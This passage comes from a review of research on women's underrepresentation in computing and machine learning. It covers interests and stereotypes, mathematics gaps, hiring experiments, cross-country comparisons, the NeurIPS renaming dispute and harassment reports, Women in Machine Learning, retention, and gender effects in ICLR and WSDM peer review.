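These results do not show where the interests come from, but some evidence points to biology. Girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a genetic condition, are exposed to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth. Adriene Beltz, Jane Swanson and Sheri Berenbaum reported in 2011 that girls and women with the condition were more interested in things than their unaffected sisters were. However, the condition can also affect a girl's body and how her parents treat her, so the hormones may not affect interests directly.

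A fixed difference in interests also does not easily explain why women's share of computing degrees halved in two decades, far too quickly for biological change to be the cause. Defenders of the interest explanation can answer that the subject changed, for instance from business data processing to engineering, and attracted different students. If so, the content and image of a degree strongly influence who enrols, and universities can change both.

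The share also differs by race. In the 2025 survey, women earned 19% of the computer science bachelor's degrees that went to White US residents, 30% for Asian residents and 31% for Black residents. Black women outnumber Black men at college by a wide margin, which partly explains their higher share. It does not explain the difference between White and Asian students, whose gender balance at college is much closer.

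### Stereotypes and belonging

Sapna Cheryan, Allison Master and Andrew Meltzoff, psychologists who worked together at the University of Washington, argue that many girls avoid computing because its image makes them think they would not fit in. They test this by changing that image in experiments and measuring whether interest in computing changes too.

In the first of these experiments, which Cheryan published with Victoria Plaut and other colleagues in 2009, students entered a computer science room containing either objects associated with male programmers, such as a *Star Trek* poster and video games, or neutral ones, such as a nature poster and phone books. Women in the room with neutral objects were as interested in computer science as men. Women in the other room were much less interested. The objects had little effect on men's interest.

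Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff tested the same idea with 269 high-school students in *Computing Whether She Belongs* (2016). In two experiments, they showed the students pictures or descriptions of computer science classrooms. Girls were nearly three times as likely to express interest in a course if the classroom lacked the stereotypical objects, while boys had no clear preference.

In surveys of 2,277 children and teenagers reported in *Gender Stereotypes About Interests Start Early* (2021), many pupils, some as young as six, believed that girls were less interested than boys in computer science and engineering. Girls who held this belief more strongly were less interested themselves. Surveys cannot show which came first, so the researchers ran two experiments with 172 children aged eight and nine. They told the children that girls liked one activity less than boys did, and that girls and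 boys liked another equally. About 35% of the girls chose the first activity and 65% the second. The activities themselves did not favour either choice, so the description caused the difference.

These experiments measure a choice or an opinion within minutes, but a trial in France tracked which degree programmes students entered. Thomas Breda, Julien Grenet, Marion Monnet and Clémentine Van Effenterre sent women scientists into randomly chosen high-school classes for an hour. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the share who went on to a selective and male-dominated science or engineering programme rose from 11% to 14.5%. The increase came almost entirely from girls with high marks in mathematics. The effect was large for a one-hour visit, but most of the gap between girls and boys remained.

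Universities have achieved larger changes on their own campuses. At Carnegie Mellon University, women's share of new computer science students rose from 7% in 1995 to 42% in 2000. The university stopped favouring applicants with programming experience, offered different introductory courses and worked with high-school teachers. This was not an experiment, and a famous university can attract talented women from across the country, so the same gains may not be achievable nationally. But it did show that a programme could admit many more women when it stopped favouring experience that boys were more likely to have.

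### Mathematics, preparation and confidence

*Rapid Emergence of a Maths Gender Gap in First Grade* (Pauline Martinot and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest study of when boys move ahead in mathematics. It covers every first- and second-year pupil in France over four years, 2.65 million children. Boys and girls started school with almost the same scores, but boys were clearly ahead after four months, and after a year the gap was about 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers could separate the effects of age and schooling because children in one class differ in age by up to a year. The gap grew with time spent at school, not with age, and it appeared in every type of school and at every level of family income.

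A gap of 0.20 in mathematics scores is too small to explain why women are a quarter of computing graduates. If computing took everyone who scored above the average boy, women would be about 46% of the field. If it took only those who scored as high as the top 5% of boys, women would still be about 39%. The share at the top may be lower than this, because boys' scores are more spread out. But students don't need to be in the top 5% in mathematics to study computing, and many of the men who study it scored well below that.

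For *Understanding Persistent Gender Gaps in STEM* (2020), Joseph Cimpian, Taek Kim and Zachary McDermott followed about 6,000 American students from high school into college. Men whose earlier results in mathematics and science were in the lowest 1% were as likely to major in physics, engineering or computer science as women whose results were better than those of 80% of students. If ability were the main factor in who entered these majors, very few of the lowest-scoring men would have done so.

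Whether students are better at mathematics or reading may matter more than their ability in mathematics alone. Girls are more often good at mathematics and even better at reading, which gives them attractive choices outside technical fields. Breda and Clotilde Napp tested this explanation in 2019 with data on about 300,000 fifteen-year-olds in 64 countries. Students' advantage in mathematics over reading accounted for up to 80% of the gap between boys and girls in plans to study mathematics-related subjects. This does not prove that reading ability causes the gap, because students who expect to work with language may put more effort into reading.

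Confidence and experience are hard to separate from stereotypes. In *Why Are Some STEM Fields More Gender Balanced Than Others?* (2017), Cheryan and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that computer science, engineering and physics differ from more balanced sciences mainly in their masculine culture, in how little contact most pupils have with them early on, and in how much less confident girls are than boys. The same research group ran the experiment that best supports a role for experience, with 96 six-year-olds, some of whom programmed a toy robot. Girls who programmed the robot were more interested in technology and more confident about it than girls in the comparison groups. The study measured their interest soon afterwards, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

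### Hiring

Experiments on hiring give evaluators identical or equivalent applications under a man's or a woman's name. The two most famous reached opposite results.

In *Science Faculty's Subtle Gender Biases Favor Male Students* (2012), Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics to judge an application for a laboratory manager job. Half saw it under the name John and half under the name Jennifer. The professors rated John as more competent and more employable, and suggested an average salary of $30,238 for him and $26,508 for Jennifer. The differences ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 standard deviations, and women on the faculty favoured John as much as men did.

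In *National Hiring Experiments Reveal 2:1 Faculty Preference for Women on STEM Tenure Track* (2015), Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci asked 873 professors of biology, engineering, economics and psychology to read descriptions of candidates for an assistant professorship and rank them. When a man and a woman had equivalent records, the professors preferred the woman by about two to one. Only male economists showed no preference.

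The experiments differ in ways that may reconcile their results. Moss-Racusin and colleagues deliberately made their applicant decent but not outstanding, so that evaluators would have doubts and stereotypes could influence their judgment. Williams and Ceci's candidates were excellent, and most participants read summaries of a search committee's opinions instead of full CVs. A professor who compares a man and a woman side by side may also guess the study's purpose and choose the answer that looks fair. To test this, Williams and Ceci had some participants rate a single candidate, and women again did better.

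Later studies have also had conflicting results. In a study published in 2020, Asia Eaton and colleagues sent CVs for a postdoctoral position to 251 professors at eight American universities. Physicists rated men as more competent and more employable than women with the same CV, but biologists did not. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 775 academics in Iceland, Norway and Sweden, who rated women somewhat higher than men.

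In field experiments on hiring, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers, who don't know they are being studied. Michael Schaerer and colleagues combined 85 such studies, with 361,645 applications, in *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (2023). Employers used to call men back more often than women for traditionally male jobs, but that advantage disappeared around 2009 and, if anything, slightly reversed. The studies cover ordinary jobs in many countries, and few resemble how machine-learning researchers are hired, often through personal contacts and internships.

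In 2023 Ceci, Williams and the economist Shulamit Kahn published an adversarial collaboration, a joint review by researchers who began with different views of the evidence. They examined studies from 2000 to 2020 on six areas of academic life. Bittmann and Bornmann (2026), in *Female participation in science in the past 125 years*, summarise the result as parity in hiring, grants, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, with disadvantages for women in teaching ratings and salaries. Ceci, Williams and Kahn went further on hiring, concluding that women had an advantage over men.

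Its conclusions apply to people already competing for permanent academic posts, mostly in the United States. They do not cover hiring in companies, where most new computing PhDs go. They also do not cover harassment or the atmosphere at conferences, which can drive people away even when no decision on an application is biased.

The hiring figures in the Taulbee Survey are consistent with the collaboration's result, since women's share of new assistant professors was slightly above their share of doctorates. Even strong bias at this stage could not explain most of the shortage of women, because three-quarters of applicants are already men.

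### Countries with more equality

Women tend to earn a smaller share of technical degrees in countries where men and women are more equal, according to *The Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education* (2018) by Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary. They compared school results from 67 countries and regions, covering about 472,000 pupils, with data on university degrees. The correlation between women's share of technical degrees and a country's score on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality was −0.47. One might expect the reverse if discrimination and stereotypes were the main reasons for the gap. Stoet and Geary's explanation was that women in poorer and less equal countries choose technical degrees for the secure income, while women elsewhere are freer to follow their interests.

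Sarah Richardson and colleagues could not reproduce the figures and found that the measure was not what the paper had described. Stoet and Geary had written about women's percentage among technical graduates. They had in fact calculated

$$\frac{f}{f+m},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of women graduates who take a technical degree and $m$ the fraction of men graduates who do. This ignores how many women and men graduate. Suppose that a country has 60 women and 40 men among every 100 graduates, and that 20% of the women and 40% of the men study a technical subject. Women then earn 12 of the 28 technical degrees, or 43%, but the formula gives 33%. In Algeria, women earned about 53% of the technical degrees and the formula gave about 41%.

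Richardson and colleagues showed in a 2020 commentary that the correlation weakened or disappeared with other reasonable measures of women's representation and of equality. They also argued that comparing countries cannot show why individual women choose their degrees.

Stoet and Geary corrected the description of their method and defended the measure in *The Gender-Equality Paradox Is Part of a Bigger Phenomenon* (2020). They argued that because women outnumber men at many universities, women's raw percentage of technical degrees reflects how many women go to university as well as what they choose to study. They also cited studies that found larger differences between men and women in personality and other measures in more equal countries.

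Stoet and Geary have a good case for their choice of measure if the question is what women prefer to study, but the plain percentage is the right measure of how many women a country supplies to its technical workforce. The dependence of their result on the equality index is a more serious weakness, because a general law about equality should hold whichever index is used. Even at face value, a correlation of −0.47 leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

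The figures for AI in the previous section are just as mixed. Women's share of AI authors and inventors is higher in Saudi Arabia and India than in Sweden, as Stoet and Geary would predict, but it is lowest in Japan and South Korea, which score low on the equality index. Vargas-Solar (2025), in *Bridging the Divide*, attributes the relative success of Sweden and Finland to quotas, funding and programmes for women. However, women earn 25% of new bachelor's degrees in information and communication technology in Finland, which is no higher than their share in computer science in the United States.

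Breda, Napp and two colleagues offered a different explanation in *Gender Stereotypes Can Explain the Gender-Equality Paradox* (2020). They estimated how strongly pupils in 64 countries associated mathematics with boys. The stereotype was stronger in richer and more equal countries, and once they accounted for it, the link between equality and the gap in boys' and girls' interests disappeared. If they are right, a country can give women equal rights and pay while its pupils still regard some subjects as male. But they measured stereotypes from pupils' own attitudes to mathematics, so the measure may partly capture the difference in interests it is supposed to explain.

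### Which explanations compete

The explanations based on interests and on stereotypes conflict less than the public argument suggests. Both sides accept that, by the end of high school, fewer girls than boys want to study computing. They disagree about how much of that difference would remain if girls grew up without the stereotypes. The experiments show that a description or a poster can change a girl's interest, but the large and consistent difference in questionnaires suggests that such small changes will not remove the whole gap. Biology and social influences could both affect interests, and researchers in neither tradition have measured how much each contributes.

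Two strong versions of these theories conflict with each other, and neither fits the evidence. Innate interests alone would not explain why women's share fell from 37% to 18%, or why it differs so much between White and Asian Americans. Stereotypes or unequal opportunities alone would not explain why women's share is not clearly higher in the countries that have done most to remove legal and economic barriers.

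Differences in preparation are consistent with either account. Girls who expect not to enjoy computing take fewer computing classes, start college with less experience and feel less confident, which gives them another reason to choose a different field. Strength in reading has a similar effect because it makes other subjects more attractive.

The timing of the gap limits how much discrimination in hiring can explain, more than it limits any other explanation. Such discrimination could still help to explain who gets the best jobs in companies, where the evidence is thinnest, or why women's share declines with rank. It could also discourage teenagers who expect to face it, even if employers no longer practise it. The results of the CV experiments are compatible if bias varies from place to place. For example, a physics professor may underrate a woman with an average record while a biology committee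 competes to hire a woman with an excellent one.

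## Conference culture: the NIPS name dispute and Women in Machine Learning

Much of the public evidence about how women are treated once they work in machine learning concerns its conferences, where researchers present papers, meet collaborators and look for jobs. The largest conference is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which used the acronym NIPS until November 2018 and has used NeurIPS since.

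### Accounts of harassment

A band of researchers played at the closing party of the December 2017 conference, and one member joked about the sexual misconduct allegations against the US senator Al Franken. Attendees complained on Twitter, and the band member apologised. Kristian Lum, a data scientist who had not been at the conference, then published a blog post about her experiences in Bayesian statistics, a field that underlies part of machine learning.

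Lum wrote that the man who made the joke had touched her leg during her informal presentation at a 2010 conference and had later sent her suggestive messages. She also wrote that another man, whom she called S, had grabbed her while she was swimming with other researchers at the same event. Bloomberg's *Google Researcher Accused of Sexual Harassment, Roiling AI Field* (2017) identified S as a senior researcher at Google, citing two people who had heard about the conduct from women who accused him.

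In January 2018 Google said it had investigated and the employee no longer worked there, but would not comment further, Bloomberg (2018) reported. The man who made the joke told Bloomberg he wanted to defend himself but could not comment while his university investigated.

Lum also explained why she had not complained earlier. In a passage reprinted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2017), she retold a story that circulated among women graduate students, in which a professor groped a student at a party and a senior woman professor told the student she would have to get used to it if she wanted to stay in the field. The story is second-hand, but it suggests what students expected if they reported someone. Katherine Heller, then an assistant professor at Duke University, told Bloomberg that several other women had contacted her with similar stories about other men.

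The American Statistical Association (ASA), the main professional body for American statisticians, had set up a task force on harassment a month before Lum's post. In October 2018 the ASA invited all 15,769 of its members to answer an anonymous questionnaire, and 3,507 did. Langer Research, the polling company that ran it, reported that 14% of the women who answered had experienced harassment or possible harassment at an ASA event, and 58% had at work, in graduate school or at other professional events. A third of the women reported sexually inappropriate behaviour or gender discrimination at ASA events, most often disrespect or condescension.

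These percentages cannot be applied to all members because people who had experienced harassment may have been more likely to answer, as McClure, Benn and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *ASA Task Force on Sexual Harassment and Assault Provides Summary Report*. If women answered at the same 22% rate as members overall, and no woman who did not answer had experienced harassment, the 14% would fall to about 3% of all women members and the 58% to about 13%. The true figures are probably well above these minimums. The survey is only a rough guide to conferences like NeurIPS, because it covered statisticians, and machine learning has a different mix of people and a larger industry presence.

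### The first decision on the name

"Nips" is slang for nipples and an old slur against Japanese people. In March 2018 professors and students at Johns Hopkins University asked the conference board to change the name, writing that the ease of making sexual puns on it created a hostile environment. In April the board said it was considering a change, according to Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018), and began asking for opinions.

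The complaints were about behaviour as well as the name. At the 2017 conference, Elon Musk joked about the acronym on stage, some participants wore lewd T-shirts that played on it, and an associated event was called TITS. The Next Web reported that a sponsor had hired a female contortionist for a private party, which made some attendees uncomfortable.

The board sent a questionnaire to 23,300 people who had attended in the previous five years, and 2,270 replied, about one in ten. The Register's *Top AI conference NIPS won't change its name amid growing protest* (2018) published the answers by gender. The table combines the "agree" and "strongly agree" answers, and does the same for the two kinds of disagreement.

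| Respondents | For a new name | Neutral | Against | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 130 (44%) | 47 (16%) | 117 (40%) | 294 |
| Men | 530 (28%) | 322 (17%) | 1,029 (55%) | 1,881 |
| Another gender or undisclosed | 14 (15%) | 9 (9%) | 72 (76%) | 95 |
| All | 674 (30%) | 378 (17%) | 1,218 (54%) | 2,270 |

Synced wrote that supporters and opponents of changing the name were almost equal in number, but this was true only among women. Women favoured the change by 13 answers, a margin small enough to be due to chance. Opposition was strongest among men in Europe and Asia, according to Quartz's *So you think being called NIPS SUX?*, perhaps because the acronym means little in other languages.

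In late October the board announced it would keep the name for now, because the poll had produced neither a consensus nor a popular alternative. Its president, Terrence Sejnowski, told The Register that the board had relied almost exclusively on women's answers and comments. If so, the board saw an even split rather than a clear majority against change. It promised other measures instead, including childcare, two diversity and inclusion chairs, and more support for groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI.

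### The petition and the new acronym

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a research director at the chip company Nvidia, started a petition and the hashtag #ProtestNIPS. The petition said that the acronym "encourages sexism and is a slur". More than 1,200 people had signed by the end of October, and nearly 2,000 eventually did. Synced (2018) reported that Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, had signed, and that people in universities and companies had threatened a boycott. One startup withdrew its sponsorship.

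On 16 November the board adopted NeurIPS, which some researchers were already using. One had bought the address neurips.com to host the conference's content until the board made the change. The conference's full name stayed the same.

### The arguments over the name

Anandkumar and Dean made the case for the change in *What's in a name?* (Witten, Fertig and colleagues, 2018), written with the biostatisticians Daniela Witten and Elana Fertig. They argued that the old acronym was itself a form of gender harassment, a term that the US National Academies use for sexist hostility and crude behaviour. Besides the jokes at the conference, they pointed to online searches that led to pornography, and to students whose advisers had sent them links to a pornographic site with nearly the same address as the conference's.

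They also criticised the poll for going only to past attendees, which left out anyone who had stayed away because of the name or the atmosphere. This objection is sound, and women's support may have been higher than 44%. But nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and those who did may have felt more strongly than the rest, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

They also objected that the board had counted answers equally. They thought one person's feeling of marginalisation should carry more weight than another's preference for the familiar name, so a majority should not decide an issue that harms a minority. The principle is reasonable, but it does not settle this case, because some women thought the change itself was demeaning. One told the board that considering a change over "an adolescent reference to a woman's body" treated her as a woman first and a scientist second.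 Gizmodo quoted another, who had experienced harassment by male academics and wanted the problem addressed but found this approach almost offensive. Supporters could still answer that any offence caused by the change might occur only once, while the old name would invite the same jokes every year.

The best-known case against the change is *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, an email by the psychologist Steven Pinker that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog in December 2019. Pinker argued that the conference should punish people who make demeaning puns instead of giving up an innocent word to them. He also thought that protecting women from a mild double meaning implied that they were delicate, and that the episode made academics look foolish to the public.

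Pinker also wrote that "nip" is not a sexual word, but the board had already acknowledged that it was slang for a body part. In defending the name, the board cited the *Oxford English Dictionary* as evidence that this slang came into use years after the conference chose its acronym in 1987. That evidence supports the claim that the founders meant no harm, but not the claim that the word had no sexual meaning in 2018. Pinker's email did not address the racial slur, which was decades older than the conference.

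Other opponents had practical reasons. Some researchers feared that people would no longer recognise the conference, but it kept its standing under the new acronym. Ariel Herbert-Voss, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought that a code of conduct, childcare and travel scholarships would do more for women than a new name. Witten and colleagues also supported those measures and replied that the board could do both.

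People on both sides said they could not speak freely. Anandkumar said senior men had told women who worked with them not to sign the petition, and a doctoral student gave The Register a similar account. Witten and colleagues wrote that women who supported the change, including some of the four authors, had received abuse and physical threats. A year later, researchers who opposed the change wrote to Aaronson and Pinker that saying so publicly would endanger their careers. These accounts are all testimony, and they do not contradict each other, since a student's freedom to speak depends on who runs the laboratory.

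Neither side had data on whether the name kept women away. Erin LeDell, who founded the non-profit Women in Machine Learning and Data Science, called the decision to keep the name disappointing. But she had stopped attending the conference after 2016 for a different reason, the culture of parties and drinking that came with company money.

### Codes of conduct and reporting channels

The conference introduced a new code of conduct in 2018, according to NeurIPS's *Diversity & Inclusion*. Heller became one of the conference's two diversity and inclusion chairs, and the organisers held a public meeting on the subject that December. Reshama Shaikh, a data scientist who had helped write a code for the open-source organisation NumFOCUS, had offered to work on a common set of rules and received no answer for five months. She told The Register that the code the board accepted was "skeletal" about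 how organisers would handle violations.

Members of the ASA raised the same concern. More than 800 commented on its policy, and many asked whom to report to, how investigations would work and what would happen to anyone found to have broken the rules. The association provided an ombudsperson, an independent official who hears complaints in confidence, at its main conference in summer 2018 and approved a revised conduct policy that November. The task force recommended that outsiders handle reports as far as possible, to protect people's identities and keep colleagues from judging one another. In April 2019 the board outlined a procedure for reporting and investigating misconduct.

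Before these reforms, how a complaint was handled depended on who received it. In October 2017 Lum saw that S was a candidate for the board of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis. She told its president about his behaviour, and the society took him off the ballot. After her post appeared, the president said that the society was writing protocols for conduct and for supporting members who had experienced harassment.

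A conference can exclude someone from its events but has little power over that person's job. Employers have more, and their procedures have also drawn complaints. In 2022 former employees of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the *Financial Times* that the company had mishandled allegations of assault, harassment and bullying. According to Fortune (2022), one woman filed an internal complaint in December 2019 saying that a senior researcher had sexually assaulted her twice.

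The ASA survey ran before the association approved its revised policy, so it could serve as a baseline for a second survey. Without a second survey, a rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that harassment had become more common or that people had come to trust the reporting channel.

### Women in Machine Learning

Women in Machine Learning (WiML) began as a workshop in 2006, before any of these disputes. Jenn Wortman Vaughan, now at Microsoft Research, and other researchers started it to connect the few women in the field and encourage mentoring. A board of directors oversees WiML, and its workshop has long taken place alongside NeurIPS.

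The 20th WiML workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025, with invited speakers, short talks, posters and mentoring sessions on research and careers. People of any gender could attend, but presenters had to be women or non-binary, according to WiML (2025). WiML also runs smaller events. It held a symposium lasting most of a day at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver in July 2025, described in ICML's *WiML* (2025), and planned a social event with a panel and group discussions for ICLR.

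WiML gives women a place to present work and meet senior researchers, but nobody appears to have measured whether it keeps them in the field. Simply comparing attendees with other women would be misleading, because those who submit a poster and travel to a conference are probably already more committed to research and more likely to stay even without the workshop.

A mentoring programme in economics avoided this problem by admitting people by lottery when it had more applicants than places. Donna Ginther, Janet Currie, Francine Blau and Rachel Croson reported in 2020 that women assistant professors who won a place were more likely than those who lost to stay in academia and to win tenure at a highly ranked university. The programme put women who already had faculty jobs in small groups with senior mentors in their own area, so WiML's effect on students could be smaller. WiML could run a similar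 test by randomly choosing among equally qualified applicants for its travel grants.

### Diversity programmes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed orders that ended diversity programmes in the US government and told federal agencies to act against programmes they considered illegal at contractors and grant recipients. Meta closed its main diversity programmes the same month, and Google dropped its diversity hiring targets in February. Both companies employ many machine-learning researchers and sponsor the field's conferences, so groups such as WiML had reason to expect less support.

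The events have continued. WiML held a symposium at ICML in Seoul in July 2026 and offered selected participants money for registration and travel, according to its call for submissions (WiML, 2026). Speakers and poster presenters were still to be primarily women, non-binary or gender-nonconforming people. ICML again invited proposals for affinity workshops, the general term for events run by and for a particular group. The NeurIPS 2026 affinity programme helped pay for researchers to attend, according to MusIML's *CFP* (2026), a call for papers from a group for Muslims in machine learning.

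Applicants for the 2026 grants had to certify that they were eligible under US sanctions, a condition that appears to be new but is unrelated to diversity policy. WiML (2026) reserved the right to refuse or withdraw a grant on those grounds. It is harder to tell whether companies now give these groups less money, since an event can keep its name and format while funding fewer travellers.

### Why women leave

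Vargas-Solar judged the available data too fragmented and too often proprietary to compare the careers of women and men in AI. Companies rarely publish data on departures by gender and job. *Where Are the Women?*, a 2021 report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that women in AI and data science jobs in the technology industry changed jobs more often than men and were more likely to leave the industry. These figures do not show the reasons for the difference.

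Individual accounts give reasons but do not show how common those reasons are. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and had advised NeurIPS on diversity in 2018, left the company in 2020. She said that Google had fired her, while Google said that she had resigned. ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* reported an email from that time in which she wrote that the company had no incentive to hire more women and retaliated when she raised the issue.

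The best measurements come from groups wider than machine learning. *Gender and Retention Patterns Among U.S. Faculty* (Spoon et al., 2023) tracks 245,270 professors in American departments that grant doctorates. Women left academia at higher rates than men at every career stage. The difference came largely from less prestigious universities, tenured professors and fields outside science and technology, so it is probably smaller in computing than in academia as a whole.

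Spoon and colleagues also asked professors why they had left or thought of leaving. Women were more likely than men to feel pushed out and less likely to feel drawn by a better opportunity, and they mentioned workplace atmosphere more often than work-family balance. These differences appeared even in fields where women and men left at the same rate, so equal departure rates in computing would not prove that women and men were equally content there.

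*Why Do Women Leave Science and Engineering?* (2016), an earlier study of American graduates by the economist Jennifer Hunt, found that pay and promotion mattered more. Hunt compared departures from those fields with departures from other occupations. Women's extra departures came from engineering rather than science. Dissatisfaction with pay and promotion explained about 60% of the gap, and family reasons were secondary. Women also left other male-dominated fields at high rates, and once Hunt accounted for this, engineering was no different.

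Care duties have a clear effect around the birth of a first child. Erin Cech and Mary Blair-Loy found in 2019 that 43% of new mothers and 23% of new fathers left full-time work in science and technology. This is consistent with Hunt's findings, because she compared women in engineering with women in other occupations, who may also leave work after having children.

It is not known how these causes rank in machine learning. High pay might keep some women in companies and draw others out of universities. A professor who joins an AI laboratory leaves academia but stays in the field. In academic computing, women's share stays at about a quarter from the bachelor's degree to the first university post, so early departures probably explain little of the gap, unless women from abroad or from other subjects are replacing many who leave.

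## Peer review at the ICLR conference

Machine-learning researchers get much of their credit from conference papers, so biased reviewing could slow a woman's career even if people at the conference treat her well. Researchers have looked for such bias mainly at ICLR, because its public record includes rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes review records only for accepted papers, so outsiders cannot calculate the rejection rate for women's submissions.

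Until 2017, ICLR used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors do not know who reviewed it. In 2018 it moved to double-blind review, which also hides the authors' names from reviewers. If reviewers had favoured some authors because of who they were, that advantage should have shrunk after the change.

### Women's scores and acceptance rates in 2020

Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, examined the 2,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2020. They looked for pronouns on authors' webpages and used first names where they found none. They assigned a gender to 94% of first authors this way, far more than software can usually classify from names alone.

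Women were first authors of 10.6% of the papers, or about 272. ICLR accepted 23.5% of these (64 papers), against 27.1% of the papers with a man as first author. At the men's rate, it would have accepted about 74. If women and men had the same underlying chance of acceptance, a gap this wide would still occur by luck about one time in five. Acceptance rates by last author were almost the same (26.3% for women and 27.1% for men).

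Reviewers also scored papers with a woman as first author 0.16 points lower on average (p = 0.085). The only scores they could give that year were 1, 3, 6 and 8.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. Here, if reviewers scored men's and women's papers alike, about one conference in 12 would still show a gap at least this large. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and this one is above that.

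The p-value calculation assumes that there is no gap, so the result does not mean the gap has a 91.5% chance of being real. The data fit a true gap of 0.3 points about as well as they fit no gap, so they do not show that women and men got equal scores. Even a tiny p-value could not show whether bias or a difference between the papers caused the gap.

One such difference could be topic, because ICLR accepts papers on some topics more often than on others. Tran and colleagues used keywords to sort papers into topics such as theory, computer vision and fairness. ICLR accepted 27.6% of men's papers and 22.1% of women's among the 1,605 that matched at least one topic. If women had kept their topics but had men's acceptance rate in each, ICLR would have accepted 27.8% of their papers, so their choice of topics should have helped them slightly.

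University rank should also have helped women a little, since they were 12.3% of first authors on papers from the ten top-ranked universities. Other differences could still matter, such as how many papers a first author had already written.

Tran and colleagues then tested the area chairs separately from the reviewers, by predicting each decision from the paper's average score and the author's gender. They found no sign of gender bias for first authors (p = 0.695) or last authors (p = 0.849), but the test was weak. Their estimate for first authors was equivalent to 0.04 points of average score, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. In the same data, area chairs favoured papers from the top ten universities by the equivalent of 0.15 points, and the test could easily have missed a gender effect of that size. It also takes the scores as given, so it would miss any bias among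 reviewers.

Papers from 2020 with a man as last author had 4.73 citations on average, against 4.16 for those with a woman as last author. But papers with a woman as first author averaged 6.2 citations, against 4.4 for those with a man.

The citation counts date from July 2020, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), so the papers had had only months to attract citations. The averages are also unstable because a few papers get most of the citations. Over 272 papers, the women's lead of 1.8 citations per paper comes to about 490 citations, which two or three very popular papers could account for. Tran and colleagues wrote in their abstract that women received fewer citations per paper, but for the 2020 papers this was true of last authors and not of first authors.

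### What changed when ICLR hid the names

Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, divided each year's ICLR papers into three equal groups by their authors' citation counts. From 2017 to 2018, when ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers, scores in the most-cited third fell significantly, while scores in the other two thirds barely changed. No group's scores changed significantly from 2018 to 2019, when both conferences were double-blind, so ordinary year-to-year drift is a less likely explanation for the 2018 fall.

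The fall in scores did not significantly change which papers ICLR accepted, probably because many papers by famous authors were good enough to be accepted even with lower scores. Whether a fall appears at all also depends on the statistical model. When Sun and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with prestige, they found no significant change after the switch (p = 0.68).

Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that double-blind reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. However, authors also changed when they put their papers online. About 12% of the 2017 papers first appeared after the decision, compared with 55% of the 2018 papers. This difference in timing could by itself affect how often the rejected papers were cited.

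A change to the scoring scale may have done more to make reviewing fair than hiding authors' names. When ICLR went from ten possible scores to four in 2020, the link between authors' prestige and acceptance weakened by about 40%. Sun and colleagues suggested that a coarse scale leaves reviewers less room to favour authors in small ways. They cited an earlier experiment by Rivera and Tilcsik, in which a coarser scale reduced gender bias in evaluations.

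Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, compared women with men, which Sun and colleagues did not. Their method measures how the gap between two groups changed from the year when reviewers saw names to the first year when they did not. They tried it first on institutions. Papers with at least one author in the United States or Canada scored 0.665 points higher than other papers in 2017 and 0.297 points higher in 2018. Manzoor and Shah attributed the fall of 0.37 points to reviewers no longer seeing the institutions (p = 0.024). The same calculation showed no significant change between later years, when all reviewing was double-blind.

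The gender comparison was between papers whose authors all appeared to be men and papers with at least one author who did not. Hiding the names moved the gap between the two groups by 0.07 points in women's favour, which could easily be chance (p = 0.647). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 points in women's favour to 0.24 points against them. That range includes a bias against women as large as the bias towards North American institutions, so the comparison cannot rule one out.

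Manzoor and Shah also studied the wording of the reviews by training a program to guess from a review which group the paper belonged to. If the program guesses well, reviewers must be writing differently about the two groups. Part of that difference could arise because the groups work on different subjects, so the researchers divided the program's success rate by that of a second program, which guessed from the paper's abstract.

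Hiding the names reduced this ratio by 0.166 for North American institutions (p = 0.002). For gender it fell by 0.468, a larger drop, but one that could be due to chance (p = 0.163). Manzoor and Shah warned that this result does not confirm that there was no gender bias. Preprints would also have hidden part of any effect, because some reviewers could still identify authors from them after 2018.

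### A randomised experiment at WSDM

Comparing one year with the next cannot fully separate the effect of a new rule from the effects of other changes. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) give an example from biology in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. After the journal *Behavioral Ecology* adopted double-blind review in 2001, the number of papers with women as first authors rose, but other researchers later found a similar rise at comparable journals that had not changed their rules.

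Tomkins and colleagues avoided the problem with an experiment at the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM), which covers a neighbouring field. They split the reviewers at random into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and institutions. Every paper went to two reviewers from each group.

Conference reviewers usually bid for the papers they would like to review. Reviewers who saw the authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers than those who did not, and favoured papers from top institutions. Compared with reviewers who did not see the names, their odds of recommending a paper were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university and 2.10 times as high if it came from a top company.

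When reviewers could see the names, their odds of recommending a paper with at least one woman among its authors were 0.78 times as high as when they could not. For example, if a reviewer who could not see the names had a 25% chance of recommending a paper, seeing them would lower the chance to about 21%. The figure for famous authors would raise the same 25% chance to about 35%.

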